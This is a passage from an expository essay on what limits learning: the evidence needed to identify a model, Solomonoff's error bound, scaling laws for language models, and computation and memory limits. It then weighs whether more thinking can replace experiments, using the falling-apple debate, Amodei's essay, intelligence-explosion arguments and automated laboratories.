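The proof compares the evidence the learner collects with the evidence its answer requires. The learner must answer "$m$" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $m$ is true and at most $\delta$ if $m'$ is true. The distributions of its answer under the two models therefore have a KL divergence of at least $\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)$. Turning data into an answer cannot increase the divergence, so the data must have at least this much. A lemma in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) shows that if we multiply each experiment's average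 number of trials by its KL divergence per trial, the sum over all experiments must be at least $\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)$.

The minimum over rivals matters because the learner has to defeat all of them. With an allowed error of 0.1%, the room gives these figures:

| True model | Best way to divide the trials | Nats per trial against the closest rival | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
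| Switch | only press the switch | 0.368 | 19 |
| Lamp | only wire the lamp to a battery | 0.368 | 19 |
| Timer | half of each | 0.255 | 27 |

The timer model takes longest to establish because no single experiment counts against both of its rivals.

The visitor doesn't know at the start which row of the table applies. In 1959, Chernoff proposed acting as if the best-supported hypothesis so far were true and choosing the experiments that best separate it from its closest rival. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) recounts that he showed, for two hypotheses, that this strategy is asymptotically optimal as the allowed error goes to zero. Chernoff later called the approach "very coarse" for moderate samples, because it relies on an estimate from a few observations as much as on one from many. He cited simulations in which a method based on the expected reduction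 in entropy did better when the allowed error was about 5%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the number of trials grows with the number of hypotheses. In the search problem of *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016), the number of trials Chernoff's test needs is proportional to the number of places to search. A later test by Naghshvar and Javidi needs a number of trials that grows only logarithmically with the number of places, under certain conditions.

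Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a bound of the same form for finding the best of several levers and gave a strategy that approaches it as $\delta$ goes to zero. Suppose two levers pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the agent wants to be 95% sure which is better. If it knows these two values but not which lever has which, the bound is 12 pulls. If it knows nothing about the values, it must rule out every pair in which the second lever is better, and the bound rises to 52. Prior knowledge makes the model class smaller, which here reduces the bound by a factor of more than four.

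Garivier and Kaufmann state their theorem for any $\delta$ below 1. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, points out that it needs $\delta \le 1/2$. If the agent is allowed to be wrong more than half the time and the two levers are nearly equal, it can pull once and guess at random, which takes fewer pulls than the theorem's minimum.

Practical methods often need many more trials than the minimum. Balsubramani tested algorithms that had to find the most accurate of 34 image classifiers by scoring them on one test image at a time. The best two differed by 1.6 percentage points. If a 10% chance of choosing the wrong classifier is allowed, the minimum is about 6,100 images. With a stopping rule proven to keep the error below that limit, the algorithms needed more than nine times the minimum. With a common rule that lacks such a proof,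 they needed more than three times the minimum. Across all the settings tested, the algorithms named the wrong model once in 19,999 completed runs, so they were much more cautious than necessary.

### Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors

A learner can predict well even when its list of candidates is infinite. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies Bayes' rule to every computable environment. It is the prediction method inside AIXI. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment $\mu$. The learner gives $\mu$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and predicts with the weighted average of all its candidates, written $\xi$.

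Since $\mu$ is part of that average, $\xi$ always assigns the data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. The natural logarithm of $\mu$'s probability divided by $\xi$'s therefore never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$. At each step, this logarithm grows on average by the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the learner's prediction, so the expected sum of these divergences is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, even over an endless sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the bound in this form.

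When each observation is one bit, the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that the learner and the true environment assign to the next bit being 1, given the bits so far, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ produces. Solomonoff published an error estimate of this kind 14 years after proposing the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

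If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 347. If the environment is also deterministic, the learner will guess the next bit wrongly at most 1,000 times. Each wrong guess means it gave the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least $\ln 2$ to a total log loss that cannot exceed $1{,}000 \ln 2$.

This bound limits the learner's errors on the data it receives, but a learner can predict that data well without identifying the environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the convergence as holding for a sequence sampled from the true environment. If two environments give that sequence the same probabilities, confusing them causes no prediction errors. Suppose the shortest programs for the switch, lamp and timer models have 50, 50 and 60 bits. A learner that receives only snapshots keeps the models at odds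 of 1,024:1,024:1 forever, even as its predictions of further snapshots become excellent. If an agent's own actions are part of the sequence, the bound covers only the actions it takes.

The bound also does not limit when the errors occur. The program for a sequence that switches from zeros to ones at step one million is only about 20 bits longer than the program for a sequence of all zeros, but the learner will make a large prediction error at that step.

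A computer can only approximate the method, and a small approximation error can greatly weaken the guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a learned predictor whose KL divergence from $\xi$, averaged over sequences weighted by their probability under $\xi$, is at most $\eta$. Such a predictor can be badly wrong on sequences to which $\xi$ assigns very low probability, and the true environment may produce one of them. The extra error can reach the order of $\eta \times 2^{K(\mu)}$, and for infinitely many environments no better guarantee is possible. For $\eta = 0.001$ and a 30-bit environment, the guaranteed limit on error rises from about 10 to around a million.

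### What a larger model can and cannot remove

Real learners have limited data and limited capacity. A learner is *data-limited* if more data of the same kind would reduce its error but more capacity would not. It is *capacity-limited* if the reverse is true. For language models, researchers estimate the two effects with a formula for the *loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word):

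$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. The loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the text from the model's predictions. If the formula is right, $E$ is the entropy, and the other two terms are the parts of the divergence due to limited model size and limited data.

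A 2022 study of a language model called Chinchilla fitted this formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. It recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Its estimate of $a$ was 0.34, so making the model ten times larger would reduce the size term by 54%. The data term would not change, and even an infinitely large model would have a loss of $E + B/D^b$.

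The Chinchilla fit assumed a steady supply of fresh text, which is now in doubt. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on training quadruples. They therefore fixed the data at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. Under the usual training method, larger models eventually got worse because they overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental details of the training text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values fixed this, and the loss then followed

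$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, which puts it about 0.035 above the floor of 3.43. A model ten times larger would gain only about 0.03. The same researchers estimated that with unlimited data as well, the loss would fall to about 1.9.

The floor depends on how the learner uses the data. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated floor from 3.43 to 3.17 on the same 200 million tokens. The usual method would need about five times as much data to match that. Both floors are extrapolations to infinite size, but an average of five models that Kim and colleagues trained still did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much data. The data term therefore measures what a particular training method fails to extract, and it may overstate how much information is missing from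 the data.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a problem with adding the two terms separately. According to the formula, going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every model size. In their 20 combinations of model and dataset size, larger models gained more. This makes sense, since a very small model can't use the extra text. They propose

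$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho},$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, not counting repetitions, $\alpha$ governs how fast the loss falls, and $\rho$ sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other. They fitted the laws to the smaller datasets and used them to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. Their law had a typical error of 0.006 and the Chinchilla formula 0.031. An infinitely large model still has a floor set by the data. The experiments went up to 1.4 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models, so it is uncertain how well the law extends to them.

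Such fits determine $E$ poorly. Xu and colleagues get 0.306, while Kim and colleagues get about 1.9 for text from the same web collection. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap, but both values lie far below any loss that either group measured. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the remaining loss comes from unpredictability in the text and how much a better-trained model could remove.

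The size and data terms do not measure failures of identification. A network that trains on endless snapshots of the room can reduce its loss to their entropy, 1.018 nats per snapshot, at which point both terms are zero. The snapshots still do not determine whether pressing the switch will light the lamp with probability 0.9 or 0.5. The formula counts tokens regardless of what they report. A page describing forty presses of the switch adds only a few hundred tokens to $D$, but it could settle this question when a billion more snapshots would not.

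### Too little computation or memory

In some problems the data are sufficient to identify the right model, but the learner lacks the computation to find it. An eavesdropper on a Diffie–Hellman key exchange is in this position. So is an attacker on a cipher with a 128-bit key who has 256 bits of encrypted text and the matching original text. Almost certainly only one key fits both, but if the cipher has no weakness, the attacker has to try the keys one by one, which would take up to about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion keys a second.

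*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains the answer, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe has existed. The author accepts that such problems don't prove that learning about the physical world is equally hard. The route problem itself is often easier than the number of routes suggests, and specialised programs have solved particular cases with tens of thousands of cities. With hard automata too, a log can imply more than a learner can compute from it.

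A learner may also be too small to store a good model. According to Javed and Sutton's (2024) *big world hypothesis*, this is normal for an agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep adapting to new experience, which is called *tracking*. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that such an agent has to choose which information to take in, keep and discard.

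For example, an agent walks through an endless row of rooms and spends 1,000 steps in each. The lamps are lit 90% of the time in every other room and 10% of the time in the rest. The agent can store only one number, its estimate of the chance of light. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.16 however many rooms the agent visits. If the agent moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new observation, its average squared error is about 0.009. It forgets each room soon after leaving, but it predicts well wherever it is. An agent with slightly more memory could learn the two kinds of room and that they alternate, and would no longer need to relearn anything.

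One objection is that any particular limit on an agent's memory is arbitrary, and a designer can often raise it. *The World Is Bigger!* answers that an agent is part of its environment, so the environment must have greater capacity. No agent can therefore store everything about its world, but the missing details may not matter for a given task. Deciding among three models of a lamp, for example, takes almost no memory.

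| What limits the learner | When it binds | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | The remaining models have a KL divergence of zero under every available trial | A different experiment or a justified assumption |
| Amount of data | The divergence is positive, but the trials so far do not add up to the required log-odds | More of the same trials, or more informative ones |
| Computation | The data favour one model, but the learner cannot find it in time | More computing time or a better algorithm |
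| Memory or model size | The best model the learner can hold predicts worse than one it cannot hold | A larger learner, or tracking |

A researcher can find out which limit binds by changing one resource and holding the others fixed. The result can be misleading if two limits are close together. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, for example, a test on a small model would have underestimated the value of more data to a large one. Which limit binds also depends on the question. A small robot may be unable to store a map of its building, need only ten more presses to be sure that a switch works, and have no way to find out what is behind a locked door.

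## Whether more thinking can replace more data

A faster or cleverer learner can find answers that its data already contain. Some writers on AI expect such a learner to need much less new data, because they think people extract very little from what they observe. Others expect even a very intelligent system to spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a famous version of the first view in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and another picture follows every ten years. The people are cleverer than we are, and they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few pictures.

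Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling ...". The argument has four premises:

1. Images contain many bits. A colour frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, has about 22 million, so three frames have about 66 million.
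2. The laws of physics are short. Mathematicians had already invented the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it.
3. The theoretical limit on learning is generous. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If every bit did so, a theory that takes 8,000 bits to write down would need only about 8,000 bits of evidence, and three frames contain over 8,000 times as many.
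4. An ideal reasoner considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, as in Solomonoff induction, so it would not overlook the right theory.

Yudkowsky concludes that the reasoner would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though not necessarily believing it. He allows that the reasoner might still find Newton's theory more likely.

Thinking alone does not settle everything in the story either. After years of work on the first picture, two kinds of theory remain. One treats the picture as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture count heavily against the leading versions of the grid theory. The third picture then forces people to make a major change to equations they had thought nearly right.

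### What three frames can settle

If an apple falls with constant acceleration $a$, its height at time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

The learner doesn't know the starting height $h_0$, the starting speed $v_0$ or the acceleration. Three frames give three heights, which are just enough to calculate these unknowns, so no measurement is left to check whether the acceleration is constant.

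Suppose three video frames show that the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 cm at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. If its acceleration is constant, it will have fallen 44.1 cm at 0.3 seconds. Another formula adds $10t(t-0.1)(t-0.2)$ metres to the distance fallen. The extra term is zero in all three frames but 6 cm in the fourth, so this formula predicts 50.1 cm. The learner also has to work out the frame rate and the distance to the apple, because otherwise it can measure the acceleration only in pixels and frames.

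Many more frames would show that the acceleration is very nearly constant. They would still hardly help the learner find Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Under that law, gravity is slightly stronger at the bottom of a fall than at the top. In the time that an apple under constant gravity falls a distance $d$, an apple under Newton's law falls further by about

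$$\frac{d^2}{3R},$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius. For a fall of one metre, the difference is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ metres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about one 19,000th of a pixel. General relativity differs from Newton's theory over the same fall by roughly $10^{-16}$ metres or less, which is smaller than a proton.

A learner could in principle detect a tiny difference by averaging many measurements. Suppose it already knew everything else about the fall, and each measurement of the apple's final position had an independent error of about a millimetre. It would need about five billion measurements to favour Newton's law over constant gravity by 1,000 to 1. Averaging would not remove an error that all the measurements share, such as a slight distortion in the lens.

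Nearly all of the 66 million bits come from colour, texture, lighting and noise, so the number of bits in a picture is a poor guide to how much information it contains about gravity. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that a bit gives no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds that the learner considers possible. But the first three premises compare the length of the theory only with the total number of bits.

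### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal takes it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges the weaker reading, but thinks that inventing a theory matters only if the observations give the learner something it can use.

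On the weaker reading, the claim is almost trivially true, because the ideal reasoner in the fourth premise gives general relativity some probability before it sees any frames. The important question is whether the frames make general relativity more probable relative to its rivals.

titotal lists several rivals that explain a constant acceleration equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner has to suppose that there is something outside the picture about $10^{25}$ times as massive as the apple.

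A video of two apples would not show them attracting each other. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side may change the airflow in a way that always pushes them together or apart. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

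The spaceship example partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein noticed that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. He treated this as a principle and built general relativity on it. A reasoner could therefore get the idea for the theory from an ambiguity that its data can't resolve, though it would need other data to find out whether the theory is true.

Some readers replied to titotal that simplicity might favour the deeper theory. An apple's fall fits both Newton's and Einstein's theories, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Einstein's equation also takes only one line for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and that a rule of constant acceleration is simpler than either. General relativity looks simple mainly to someone who also has to explain how light behaves, as Einstein did.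 If it came out ahead after three frames, the prior would be the reason, as it is when we favour the hypothesis that emeralds are green over the hypothesis that they are grue.

Another reply is that the background contains more evidence than the fall does. Shadows, coloured fringes from the lens and refraction in drops of water are evidence about light. The existence of apples is evidence too, because most conceivable laws would not produce apples or people to film them. This is a better argument for Yudkowsky's view than the motion of the apple. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, far less detail than a spectrum. And titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. A reasoner might still infer something about the programmers' world, but working out which laws lead to apples and programmers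 could take more computation than any real machine can do.

Another problem with the second premise is that the laws of physics, even if they are short, aren't enough to predict the pixels. A candidate model also needs a description of the planet, the apple, the camera and the way the camera encodes an image, and this could be far longer than the laws. For a short clip, the shortest program that fits might just move a patterned red disc down a screen. The true laws gain an advantage as the data become more varied, because the learner describes them only once and can use them for every scene.

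### Substitutes for experiments

A real AI system would start with far more than three frames. It would have records of earlier experiments and could ask for new experiments. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They agree that waiting would limit how much fast thinking can achieve. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times faster overall. In general, if a fraction $w$ of a project's time cannot be shortened, the project can be made at most $1/w$ times faster, which is 3 times for the shopping trip.

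However, they argue that a sufficiently intelligent researcher could also reduce the waiting, in several ways:

- It could find the answer in earlier observations, or learn from a simulation.
- It could replace a slow test with a faster one, or with many quick but less reliable tests in parallel.
- It could run several tests at once and untangle the combined results by calculation.
- It could build equipment that runs experiments faster. For example, it could order one bacterium that makes many drugs, instead of ordering each drug separately.
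- It could build something that works whichever of its best guesses is true, and skip the test.

Engineers already test software constantly because tests are cheap, but they plan a space probe for years and fit as many instruments into it as they can. Combining tests can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. For the panel of 20 switches and 20 lamps, five well-chosen trials were enough to find the wiring.

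Each substitute has a limit. A simulation built from known physics can show what that physics implies, but not where the physics is wrong. A thousand parallel tests on cells in a dish will all miss a side effect that occurs only in a whole body. A device that works under each of the ten best guesses may still fail if all ten are wrong.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement uses general relativity as a case study. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, when astronomers measured how the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so the wait was about three and a half years. Eight years is the time between the eclipse and 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of the bending that was half the correct size. He corrected it by working out the full theory, before anyone had successfully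 measured the effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse as evidence for general relativity, because the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Old data like this can support a new theory, since the likelihood ratio does not depend on which came first, provided nobody adjusted the theory to fit the data. But the example doesn't show that thinking can replace measurement, because astronomers had spent many decades collecting the data on Mercury, and an apple's fall contained no usable trace of the anomaly.

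The builders of the GPS satellites designed the clocks to run either with or without Einstein's correction, so they could launch before everyone agreed on the theory. They could do this because they knew exactly which two possibilities to prepare for, but they still had to use the satellites to test the theory.

The other historical case is the Human Genome Project. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. This supports the claim that people can remove a bottleneck by working on it. However, the project sped up because better machines collected data faster. Researchers could not have deduced the sequence by thinking more; they had to read it from DNA. Even with the better machines,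 the whole project took only 13% less time than planned.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks a similar question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then lists five things that would limit what such systems could do. Only some of them concern identifiability:

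| Limit | Amodei's example | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Delay. The results will settle the question when they arrive |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Identifiability, if the theories agree about everything that existing accelerators can measure |
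| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another can move chaotically | Prediction. The laws may be known, but small errors in the starting positions grow |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements | Delay, unless the necessary experiment is never allowed |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | A fixed limit on actions and computation |

The row on particle physics describes a problem like that of the swallowed drug, where more blood samples of the same kind could not determine the missing quantity. A more intelligent physicist could design a better accelerator or a cheaper experiment, but someone would still have to run the experiment.

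Chaos limits how far ahead a learner can forecast, even if it has identified the right laws. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Rules that forbid an experiment can also turn a delay into a problem of identifiability. Nobody may randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so researchers studying the effects of smoking have to combine other kinds of evidence, as they did in the 1950s.

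Amodei expects progress to speed up despite these limits. He thinks they will heavily constrain what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it will increasingly get around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He estimates that a few major discoveries, many of them new tools for measuring or changing living things, drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

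His evidence includes CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. He notes that it had been known since the 1980s but that people took about 25 years to see how to use it. This example may overstate how much time better thinking could have saved. Researchers had noticed the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Some of the 25 years therefore went into collecting evidence.

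Amodei and the supplement both accept that some experiments are necessary and that an intelligent researcher could find faster ones. They disagree mainly about how much time this would save, and neither has a measurement that settles it. The dispute about the apple is different because the data there hardly distinguish the theories.

### Data for improving AI itself

AI research may need less new information about the outside world than biology does. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems would improve AI software at an accelerating rate without much additional hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that data would run out first.

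In one version of the objection, collecting enough examples for every job would take years or decades because present methods need so many. Forethought answers that AI systems would first invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. They could develop and test it in a data centre, reusing the same data in each experiment. The method would probably transfer to other tasks even if the networks trained with it did not. For example, the AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

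The essay identifies two things that would slow the process. When AI systems invent a new technique, there are no textbooks, discussions or code by people who have used it, so systems that still need many examples would understand it poorly. Training data would also become harder to improve once they were better than what human experts could provide.

These problems would not necessarily stop the acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step still takes half as long as the one before. But this only works if the delay is about the same proportion at every stage. If the second step took twice as long as expected and the third four times as long, every step would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear.

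Forethought argues that the proportion would stay about the same because every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it. This is plausible, but it concerns systems that don't exist yet, and nobody has measured the delay. Forethought estimates that data problems would probably no more than double the length of the explosion. It also says that a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent the acceleration, and that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from each example. Kim and colleagues' experiments at least show that better training methods can extract more from a fixed set of text.

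The systems would then have to learn the jobs that people do. Forethought suggests that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have over 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from. Such recordings could save a lot of time, but they have the same limitation as Yu's robot demonstrations. A more efficient learner would need fewer recordings, but it would still have to try the actions no worker took or find evidence from someone who had tried them.

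### Automated laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* combines automated equipment with a program that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. Adam, the yeast robot, was an early system of a similar kind. These laboratories provide a practical test of how many experiments can be avoided by choosing them better, and of what causes delay when choosing is fast.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies of laboratories that search for better materials. The algorithms reached a given result in fewer experiments than a simpler method, by a median factor of 6. A random search needs 69 experiments to have an even chance of finding a recipe in the best 1%, and a reduction of that size would bring the number down to about 12.

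A good algorithm would probably save a skilled scientist less than this. The studies most often compared algorithms with random sampling, and most simulated the search using data from earlier experiments. In one comparison that used physical experiments, an algorithm and a method that spread its tests evenly each had fewer than 100 attempts at making films for solar cells. Within 85 attempts, the algorithm found four times as many good films. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the saving tends to be larger when the laboratory can vary more ingredients and settings.

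OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave much more of the work to a language model. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots prepared the mixtures, measured how much protein each produced and returned the results. After six rounds, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre.

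GPT-5 saved some work by drawing on what it already knew to suggest several useful ingredients before it had seen the paper that described the published recipe. But Smith and colleagues still tested 29,527 different mixtures over six months, and OpenAI counts more than 36,000. People also improved the DNA template, the cell extract and some of the ingredient solutions between rounds. Since the comparison is with another group's recipe, it does not show how many experiments GPT-5's choices saved, or how much of the improvement came from the people.

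Much of the time the experiments took seems to have been avoidable. Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence required at least five days. The remaining months included running 480 plates of mixtures, preparing materials and fixing problems. More robots and better planning might shorten much of this work without reducing the number of experiments. Some other processes are also much faster. *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a laboratory called PoLARIS that carried out 120 experiments on light-emitting materials in 12 hours, or one every six minutes.

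In another project, planning took only a tiny part of the time. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* relays the chemistry company Molecule.one's account of searching for a new reaction with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists then checked and corrected the plan. Most experiments failed because two starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without the problematic material worked. The team replaced that material, and the next series produced the desired compound in 37 of 96 attempts. The whole project took about a month.

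The first batch of results exposed a mistake in the plan that the planners could not see. A chemist or a better AI system might have predicted the incompatibility from existing knowledge, so the failure doesn't prove that the experiment was unavoidable. Planning ten times faster would have saved less than half an hour.

AI systems can also propose many more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that a system at Chalmers University of Technology generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of those amino acids for testing. A longer list makes choosing well more valuable, but it does not by itself produce more experimental results.

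Errors also do more harm in a laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. A system that acts on a confident guess to save a day may therefore cause harm that far outweighs the time saved.

### Mathematics

The Decoder's article *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts biology with fields such as mathematics, where computation alone can verify an idea. If someone writes a proof in enough detail, a program can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, without any new observations. A mathematician who cannot find the proof lacks only computation, like the eavesdropper on a Diffie–Hellman exchange. More thinking can therefore help directly in mathematics, and success there is weak evidence that an AI system could avoid experiments in biology.

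Thinking can fall short even in mathematics, if the axioms leave a question open. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The postulate implies that for any line and any point not on the line, exactly one parallel to the line passes through the point. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that geometries without the postulate are just as consistent as Euclid's, so no amount of thinking could have proved it from the other axioms. Their work gave Einstein the curved geometries he needed, but astronomers had to observe Mercury and starlight to find out whether space near the Sun is curved.
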